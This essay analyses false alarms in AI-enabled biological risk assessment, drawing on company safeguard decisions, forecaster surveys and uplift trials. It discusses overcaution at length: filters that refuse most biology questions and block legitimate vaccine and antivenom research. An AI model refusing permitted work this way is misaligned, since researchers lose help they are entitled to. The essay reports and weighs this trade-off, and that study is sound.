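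A company's average across all users can hide how often its safeguards block biologists. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards on Fable 5 triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at its launch in June. But that average includes sessions with programmers and other users who aren't biologists. If biologists accounted for 2% of sessions, the safeguards could have triggered in every one of theirs and the average could still have been below 5%. Blocked users still got an answer from a weaker model, so the loss was the difference between the two answers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85% in August but kept them for subjects such as virology and toxicology. Vaccine and antivenom researchers are especially likely to need help with those subjects.

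Trusted-access programmes should reduce this harm by giving vetted researchers a less restricted model. Anthropic invites biomedical organisations to apply to one in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI offers another to vetted developers and US government partners in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. There seem to be no published figures on how many biologists these programmes reach, how long applicants wait or how many legitimate applicants fail the vetting. A small laboratory without a compliance office may find it hardest to qualify.

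### Delay, money and publicity

Nobody seems to have estimated how much medical research is lost when a company delays or restricts a model because of biological risk. The loss could be large. Suppose a model would make a drug that saves 10,000 lives a year available one month sooner. Holding the model back would then cause about 830 deaths, whether or not anyone planned an attack. How often models speed up drugs by a month is unknown, so the example shows only that false alarms, like missed threats, can cause deaths.

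There is also no measurement of the money that false alarms divert from other health risks. Burglar alarms give some idea of how small costs add up. *Evaluation of Alternative Policies to Combat False Emergency Calls* reports that between 94% and 99% of burglar alarms in the United States are false, and that responding to one costs between $30 and $95. That is far less than the cost of a burglary, but the national total in 2000 was about $1.8 billion, which implies between 19 and 60 million false alarms. How much money a false alarm about AI and biology wastes depends largely on what the money buys. Vaccine factories and disease surveillance help against natural epidemics even if no attacker ever appears, while a specialist unit that only investigates chatbot users would have little other use.

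The effect of publicity is even harder to assess, because an attacker who got an idea from a warning is unlikely to say so. Researchers act as though the danger is real. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues found one hazardous theme on which most of the 52 models answered every question, and published the finding without naming the theme. Wintermute and colleagues restrict access to their full set of tasks. These choices let researchers warn developers about a gap without telling everyone else where to find it.

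A public alarm can also harm the people it concerns. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases of users whose work might support biological weapons. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that the company had found about 35 worrying research efforts in 30 days, but couldn't be certain whether the people involved intended harm. The users in the five cases were working scientists who had evaded the company's regional restrictions. Anthropic didn't identify their institutions or countries, which limits the harm to any who were doing legitimate research.

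### When people stop listening

A fixed cost of 1 unit per false alarm leaves out any effect on later alarms. Schneier (2012), in *The Problem of False Alarms*, reports an argument by the meteorologist Mike Smith about Joplin, Missouri, where a tornado killed more than 150 people in 2011. Smith argues that the sirens had sounded too often, sometimes across a whole county when the warning covered only a small part of it, and that this had trained residents not to act. His explanation is plausible, but it concerns a single disaster and he offered it afterwards. Measuring how much false alarms mattered would require comparing places that had many with places that had few, allowing for tornado strength and housing quality.

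Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, add the cry-wolf effect to the usual calculation for weather warnings. In their model, a warning's value depends on how many people comply, which depends on how many earlier warnings were false alarms.

Suppose a response costs 1 unit and the danger would do 100 units of harm. If the response prevents 90% of the harm, it is worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds 1.1%. If its effectiveness falls to 50%, the threshold rises to 2%. At a probability of 1.5%, the response would prevent an average of 1.35 units of harm before the fall but only 0.75 after it, so the alarm would no longer be worth raising.

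The threshold rises here because responding still imposes the full one-unit burden. If half a town ignores a siren and stays in bed, the town also loses half as much sleep, and sheltering remains just as worthwhile for each person who does it. A filter on an AI model can be worse than a siren in this respect, because biologists still bear its full burden while attackers move to a model without one. Attackers could easily find one, since DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 95% of the hazardous questions in Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues' test. But a less capable model may give them worse help, so the filter could still prevent some harm.

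An agency can also include lost trust in the cost of each false alarm. Suppose a real danger will come eventually, and each false alarm before then lowers the share of harm prevented by half a percentage point. That adds 0.5 units to the cost of a false alarm and raises the threshold from 1.1% to about 1.7%.

False alarms lead some people to disable their household smoke alarm, the device that gave Nesse's principle its name. *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* (2014) describes a 2010 poll in which 43% of households said an alarm had gone off in the past year, and 73% of those blamed cooking. According to the US National Fire Protection Association's *Home Fire Deaths and Smoke Alarm Fact Sheet*, half of the alarms that were present but failed to work in reported fires had missing or disconnected batteries. Nuisance alarms were the main reason people had disconnected them.

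These figures describe alarms that failed, so they don't mean half of all households disable theirs. Battery-powered alarms worked in 77% of the fires large enough to set them off. Working alarms reduce the risk of dying in a home fire by 60%, according to Firehouse's *Latest U.S. Smoke Alarm Data Reinforces Critical Importance of Fire Prevention Week* (2024). Nuisance alarms reduce the benefit, but smoke alarms are still well worth having.

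False alarms affect how sensitive a smoke alarm should be, because they lead some owners to disconnect it. Suppose one alarm detects 99% of fires but 10% of its owners disconnect it, while another detects 95% and only 2% disconnect it. The first protects against 89% of fires and the second against 93%. An engineer who tested them only in a laboratory would wrongly choose the first, because the tests wouldn't account for disconnected alarms. Warmack, Wise and Wolf (2012), in *Home Smoke Alarms*, recommend adding sensors for heat and carbon monoxide, which could help an alarm detect fires sooner without going off when someone makes toast.

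Biologists can similarly switch to a model that refuses less. If they do, the stricter company can no longer see their questions, including those from any attackers among them. Nobody seems to have measured how often refusals cause people to switch.

### The case for sounding more alarms

Pacala, Bulte and colleagues (2003), in *False alarm over environmental false alarms*, argue that environmental scientists warn too rarely. Critics had pointed to warnings that proved false. Pacala and colleagues reply that failing to act on a true warning does far more harm than acting on a false one, so scientists should expect many of their warnings to be wrong. They think the health benefits of cleaning up far exceed the cost. They also expect sceptics to keep appearing, because the people who pay for a clean-up are often not the ones who benefit.

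A long list of false alarms doesn't show that scientists raise too many. If they raise an alarm whenever the chance of a real threat is at least 1%, most alarms should be false. Whether they raise too many depends on the least convincing alarm they now raise. If acting on it still prevents more harm than it causes, they should raise some that are slightly less convincing.

*Environmental Scientists Must Stop Crying Wolf*, a hostile reply from the free-market think tank CEI, objects that the paper it criticizes ignores other uses for the money, and that alarmism could delay technologies that save lives. Both objections apply to AI and biology. CEI also complains that the paper values each life saved from air pollution at $3 million to $6 million, although the average beneficiary gains only about eight months of life. This objection is weaker for an epidemic, which could kill many people with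 decades left to live.

CEI's most serious charge is that Pacala and colleagues want scientists to mislead the public. But a scientist who announces a 5% chance of disaster hasn't misled anyone if the disaster doesn't happen. Justifying more alarms requires only acting at a lower probability of disaster, not overstating that probability.

There is also some evidence of too few alarms in AI and biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of 375 specialised biological AI tools, of which only 3% had any safeguards. It also cites a study that rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. So a general chatbot may refuse to discuss an ordinary human protein while a specialised tool with real potential for misuse has no safeguards. Raising everyone's estimate of the danger wouldn't fix this,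 because it would make the chatbot stricter too.

### Which responses are cheap enough

The smoke-detector principle fits a response that imposes little burden, even when repeated, and prevents a fair share of the harm. Another round of testing before a release usually meets these conditions, as long as it doesn't delay the model for months. So does privately warning a developer about a gap in its safeguards. Stockpiles and surveillance that would also help in a natural epidemic nearly meet them, because much of the money isn't wasted if the alarm is false.

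False alarms from narrow filters can also do little harm. Few legitimate users need instructions for getting around the checks that companies make before selling synthetic DNA, so refusing these requests does little harm. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a program that screens AI agents' plans for writing genomes. It refused none of 288 legitimate plans, though its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%. The rate could be higher among real users because the test plans followed fixed templates.

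The smoke-detector principle doesn't justify refusing most biology questions, withholding a model for a long time, publicly accusing scientists or publicising a method of attack. Some of these may still be justified, but only by an estimate of the harm they would cause and prevent. In GovAI's model, for example, the extra expected damage from AI-assisted lone attackers is about $100 billion a year. A restriction that costs society $10 billion a year would then be worthwhile if it prevented more than a tenth of that damage. If the extra damage were really a tenth as large, the same restriction would have to prevent all of it to break even. Overestimating the probability of an attack would therefore do far more harm in these decisions than in a decision about whether to run one more test.

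## How assessors of AI-enabled biological risk treat unequal errors

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, before it had determined whether the model needed them. The safeguards included more than 100 security controls, many meant to prevent theft of the model, and filters that block help with weapons. Anthropic's policy at the time required them if a model had reached a set level of capability, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below that level.

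This rule favours safeguards when there is doubt. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that "far enough below" meant Anthropic had to be 95% sure a model was below the level. It would apply the safeguards whenever it saw more than a 5% chance that a model had reached the level, and most of the models it restricted might be harmless. Nobody at the company would have to believe that a particular model was dangerous in order to restrict it.

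Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, described the decision similarly in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, saying that the company wanted to "bias towards caution". He said it couldn't rule the risk out, though it wasn't claiming to know the model was risky. Anthropic also wanted to practise running the safeguards before it needed them, so even a false alarm would have had some value. It said it might remove the safeguards if later tests showed that the model fell short of the threshold.

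In July 2025, OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out long tasks, as "High" in biology and chemistry. OpenAI defines High as being able to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. It wrote in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this and was taking a precautionary approach. OpenAI repeated the wording for GPT-5.

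"No definitive evidence" is compatible with a 5% chance or an 80% chance, and OpenAI did not give a probability. Its test results were mixed. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that did not refuse requests, and rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. But they thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgment, and that the model's mistakes could delay even a semi-experienced person by months.

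Part of OpenAI's case was about evidence rather than how harmful an error would be. Its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and it argued that several improvements could together carry a model across the threshold even if each looked minor. This is a sensible reason to think that ChatGPT agent might have crossed it. If OpenAI had relied only on how terrible an epidemic would be, its argument would have applied to every model it had ever released.

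A classification is easier to misread than a safeguard. The headline of Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) presented the precaution as a warning that the model raises the risk, though the article's first sentence has "might raise". Fortune (2025) included more of the reasoning, quoting a member of OpenAI's staff who couldn't say for sure that the model was dangerous but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, praised the decision in *Risky Business* because OpenAI had classified the model as High without definitive evidence of risk. That praise is fair if High means "apply these safeguards", but OpenAI defines it as meaning that the model can help a novice cause severe harm, and making that classification without good evidence doesn't deserve praise.

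### Anthropic's assessments in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026 and has amended it several times since. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the few leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

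Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 at the lower threshold, and to extend them to more kinds of use at the higher one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists these protections among the steps Anthropic will take regardless of what its competitors do. Anthropic's policy also recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that its users won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A developer that followed this advice would have to show that its model was safe enough, without waiting for anyone to show that it was dangerous. But Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

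Anthropic has worded its decisions differently for different models. It wrote that it would "treat" Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold, and it used the same verb for Opus 5. For the 5.1 models, it wrote that it judged them to have reached the lower threshold. Judging that a model has a capability states a belief, whereas a company can treat a model as dangerous while doubting that it is. Anthropic thought, with some uncertainty, that Sonnet 5, a less capable model, gave "limited" help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons.

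An assessor can hold a firm belief about a model's capability without estimating the risk as high. For example, *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, reports that the model had probably crossed the lower threshold, but that Anthropic considered the catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible". Anthropic still used filters, access controls and other safeguards. The low estimate presumably takes the safeguards into account, so it doesn't show how dangerous Anthropic thinks the model would be without them.

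Anthropic's February 2026 risk report discusses the threat, the models' capabilities and the safeguards in separate sections, which helps readers see such differences. Someone who thinks the company overrates its filters can dispute the safeguards section and accept the others.

Uncertainty about the higher threshold has had less effect than uncertainty about Opus 4 did in 2025. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that its 5.1 models fell short of that threshold, and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. It seems to have relied on its best judgment without requiring certainty. The contrast with 2025 is smaller than it looks, because Fable 5 originally blocked almost all biology queries, and a filter that broad blocks much of what someone developing a new weapon would ask.

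MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the Mythos 5.1 decision, urged Anthropic to develop new tests for the higher threshold with third parties, run more trials with people and commission independent risk assessments. As far as its reviewers knew, Anthropic had not introduced a new automated test for that threshold since May 2026. Because models improve quickly, old tests may miss new abilities.

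### Governments and the International AI Safety Report

Government assessments mostly describe capabilities and possibilities. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, reports test results on biology questions and plasmid design. A minister could accept all of these results and still think an attack either likely or very unlikely.

In their 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cites when explaining its filters, US intelligence agencies consider it likely that several states maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. They are more guarded about new technology, writing only that advances in biotechnology "could lead to novel biological threats". Anthropic adds that capable models could speed up the states' programmes. None of these statements is an estimate of how likely an AI-enabled epidemic is.

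The International AI Safety Report 2026 drew on about 100 experts. A University of Virginia summary, *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), describes a fundamental shift over the past year in how AI relates to biological research. This also concerns what AI can do. Researchers also cite the report to support the point that few studies have tested whether good scores on biology questions translate into better laboratory work.

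The series of reports has also popularised the phrase "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may impose useless restrictions if they act before the evidence is clear, or act too late if they wait for it. The phrase describes this choice between a false alarm and a miss, and doesn't imply that the danger is probable.

### What forecasters expected

Forecasters have to state a probability, so their forecasts are the best place to look for inflated estimates. The largest study is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey of experts and superforecasters (generalists who had done well in forecasting tournaments). Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

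In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for 2028. That estimate rose to 1.5% assuming AI had matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The superforecasters' answers were similar. Assuming AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus, the experts' median was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models better and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

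A little arithmetic shows how surprising the virology result would have been to someone who held both of the median views. If q is the chance of AI matching the virologists in time, then

0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × (risk if AI does not match them)

The last term can't be negative, so q can be at most 20%. The medians come from different people, so this needn't describe any actual expert. Most participants expected AI to reach this level after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it when the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio tested the model in April 2025.

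The panel therefore underestimated how quickly AI would improve, whereas people who exaggerated every part of the danger would have been more likely to overestimate it.

The same institute later found an error in the other direction. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of a trial in which novices attempted three core laboratory tasks, some with AI and the internet and others with the internet alone (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

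| Median forecast of novices who would finish | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected about 21 of the 77 novices with AI to finish, but four did. Virologists were the furthest off, although the groups of forecasters were small, so the differences between them could be partly chance.

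The virologists' estimates were also far too high for people who had no AI at all, which suggests that fear of AI may not explain the error. They seem to have overrated novices, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard their own work was to learn. Their two medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that it would double it. Forecasters also tend to overestimate the effects of interventions in social science, most of which are not frightening.

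Learning the trial's result changed estimates of epidemic risk only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Some caution about updating is reasonable, since the estimate covers accidents as well as attacks and concerns 2028, when models will be much better than those in the trial.

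Some of the forecasters' answers are hard to reconcile, though. Before the result, the median forecaster expected 27% of novices with AI to finish and put the risk of an epidemic at 0.3%. The forecasters gave a median risk of 0.7% when asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% finished with AI and 5% without. The imagined trial had a larger gap between its groups, which may explain some of the difference.

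There is a bigger discrepancy between the institute's two studies. The first panel put the risk for 2028 at 1.5% if AI had matched the virologists. AI had done so by the time of the later survey, but a different panel put the risk at 0.3%, even though its definition of disaster was slightly broader and included outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The second panel may not have heard about the test, or the first may have exaggerated how much the test would matter. The fivefold difference between two well-qualified panels is larger than most of the biases anyone has proposed to look for.

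### What the uplift trials found

The trial that surprised the forecasters is still the largest of its kind in a physical laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks and minimal instructions for work whose final product was a harmless virus. Half could use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their safety filters off.

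The main result depends on the nine people who finished, four with AI and five without it. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to finish, and they calculated that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues' other measurements suggest a modest benefit from AI. In the task of growing human cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 monitored steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would finish. They may also have been wrong about how much AI helps, but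 the trial doesn't exclude their estimate that it would multiply the share who finished by a little over two.

The benefit is much larger for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and did better than experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. The models alone often did better than novices using them.

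Amazon ran the largest trial by number of participants, in which 527 novices wrote plans for imaginary attacks in four areas, including biology (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). Experts graded the plans without knowing which novices had used AI.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
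| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Laboratory work | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Gupta and colleagues | 139 in biology | Written plans | No material uplift in biology |

Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as "material" only if it was at least 10% of the scale on some measure, was statistically significant after a correction for the number of measures, and appeared both when people wrote a plan with AI from the start and when they used AI to revise an existing plan. Each requirement makes a false alarm less likely and a miss more likely, the reverse of how engineers set a smoke detector.

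Their recommendations are more cautious than their test. They advise extra safeguards and retesting before a wide release if a model exceeds certain supporting thresholds, even without material uplift. In biology, the model exceeded two of these thresholds. For one of them, experts rated 19% of the model's instruction as good as an expert's, and the threshold was 10%.

A small trial can encourage complacency if people treat a non-significant result as evidence of safety. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a trial in which 20 people planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial tested whether the company's Beam model helped them more than Kimi K3, an existing model. The difference was not statistically significant, and Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help.

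A trial of twenty people is too small to support that conclusion. If ten people used each model, and one succeeded with the first and five with the second, the difference would still not be significant at the usual 5% level. Reflection acknowledges that its estimates are uncertain and that one participant's unusual score had a large effect. Calling the trial inconclusive would have been safer. A company with a model to release has a reason to prefer the more reassuring interpretation.

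### Which forecasts anyone can check

A forecaster who gives a rare event several times its true probability scores almost the same as one who gets the probability right. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. After a year without an epidemic, someone who said 0.3% gets a nearly perfect penalty of 0.000009, and someone who said 1.5% gets 0.000225, which is also nearly perfect. If there is an epidemic, their penalties are 0.994 and 0.970, both terrible scores.

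Asking more people doesn't help. If 77 forecasters give a probability for 2028, there will still be only one outcome to compare their forecasts with.

Forecasts on nearer questions can be checked within months. Forecasters can predict when a model will pass a particular test, how many novices will finish a laboratory task, how often hired attackers will get past a company's filters, or what share of suspicious test orders DNA suppliers will catch. The results described above show that such checks work, since they revealed that one forecast of AI progress was years too slow and one forecast of novices' success was five times too high.

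It is harder to infer from a good record on these questions that someone is also right about the risk of an epidemic. Parry and colleagues found that the 15 people who best predicted the laboratory trial gave a median estimate of 0.18% for the epidemic risk, compared with 0.3% for everyone. This is only weak evidence that the others' estimates were too high, because it comes from 15 people and one trial, and skill at predicting what novices will do in a laboratory may be of little help in predicting what terrorists will do.

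The middle half of all the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed considerably after people saw the trial's result and one another's forecasts. Some of this narrowing may be learning and some may be conformity. If a panel agrees on a wrong number, readers have less reason to doubt it than if the panel disagrees.

### Critics on both sides

People who think the risk is overstated usually point to everything an attacker needs besides information. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that access to knowledge is only one part of the chain that leads to harm. It cites an earlier RAND trial in which 45 people planned attacks, and those with AI did not score significantly higher than those with the internet alone. That trial used models from 2023, so it is less relevant now. Hong and colleagues' study supports the argument better. Participants in both groups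 rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

Those who think the risk is understated can cite the same trial. It used models from summer 2025, some novices used them very little, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. The trials also focus on novices. The experts who tested ChatGPT agent thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers moving from another field, who already have laboratory experience and judgment. A trial without such people could find no uplift even if the model would help them a great deal.

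However, Hong and colleagues made the task easier than a real attempt would be. They supplied the laboratory and materials and let people complete the steps separately, so an actual novice would face problems that their volunteers didn't. The trial could therefore overestimate what novices can do and underestimate how much AI helps them.

Much of the disagreement is about how long laboratory skill will remain an obstacle. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. But it also describes systems that plan and carry out experiments by themselves, and junior researchers who edited genes successfully with AI's guidance. If machines take over more of the physical work, the large benefits that Zhang and colleagues measured in computer-based tasks will matter more, and the sceptics'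 best argument will weaken.

The forecasters' later predictions could test this. After seeing the 2025 result, they expected 7% of novices with AI to finish the same laboratory tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If a quarter of the novices finished in a repeat with current models, the forecasters would have gone from overestimating novices' success to underestimating it.
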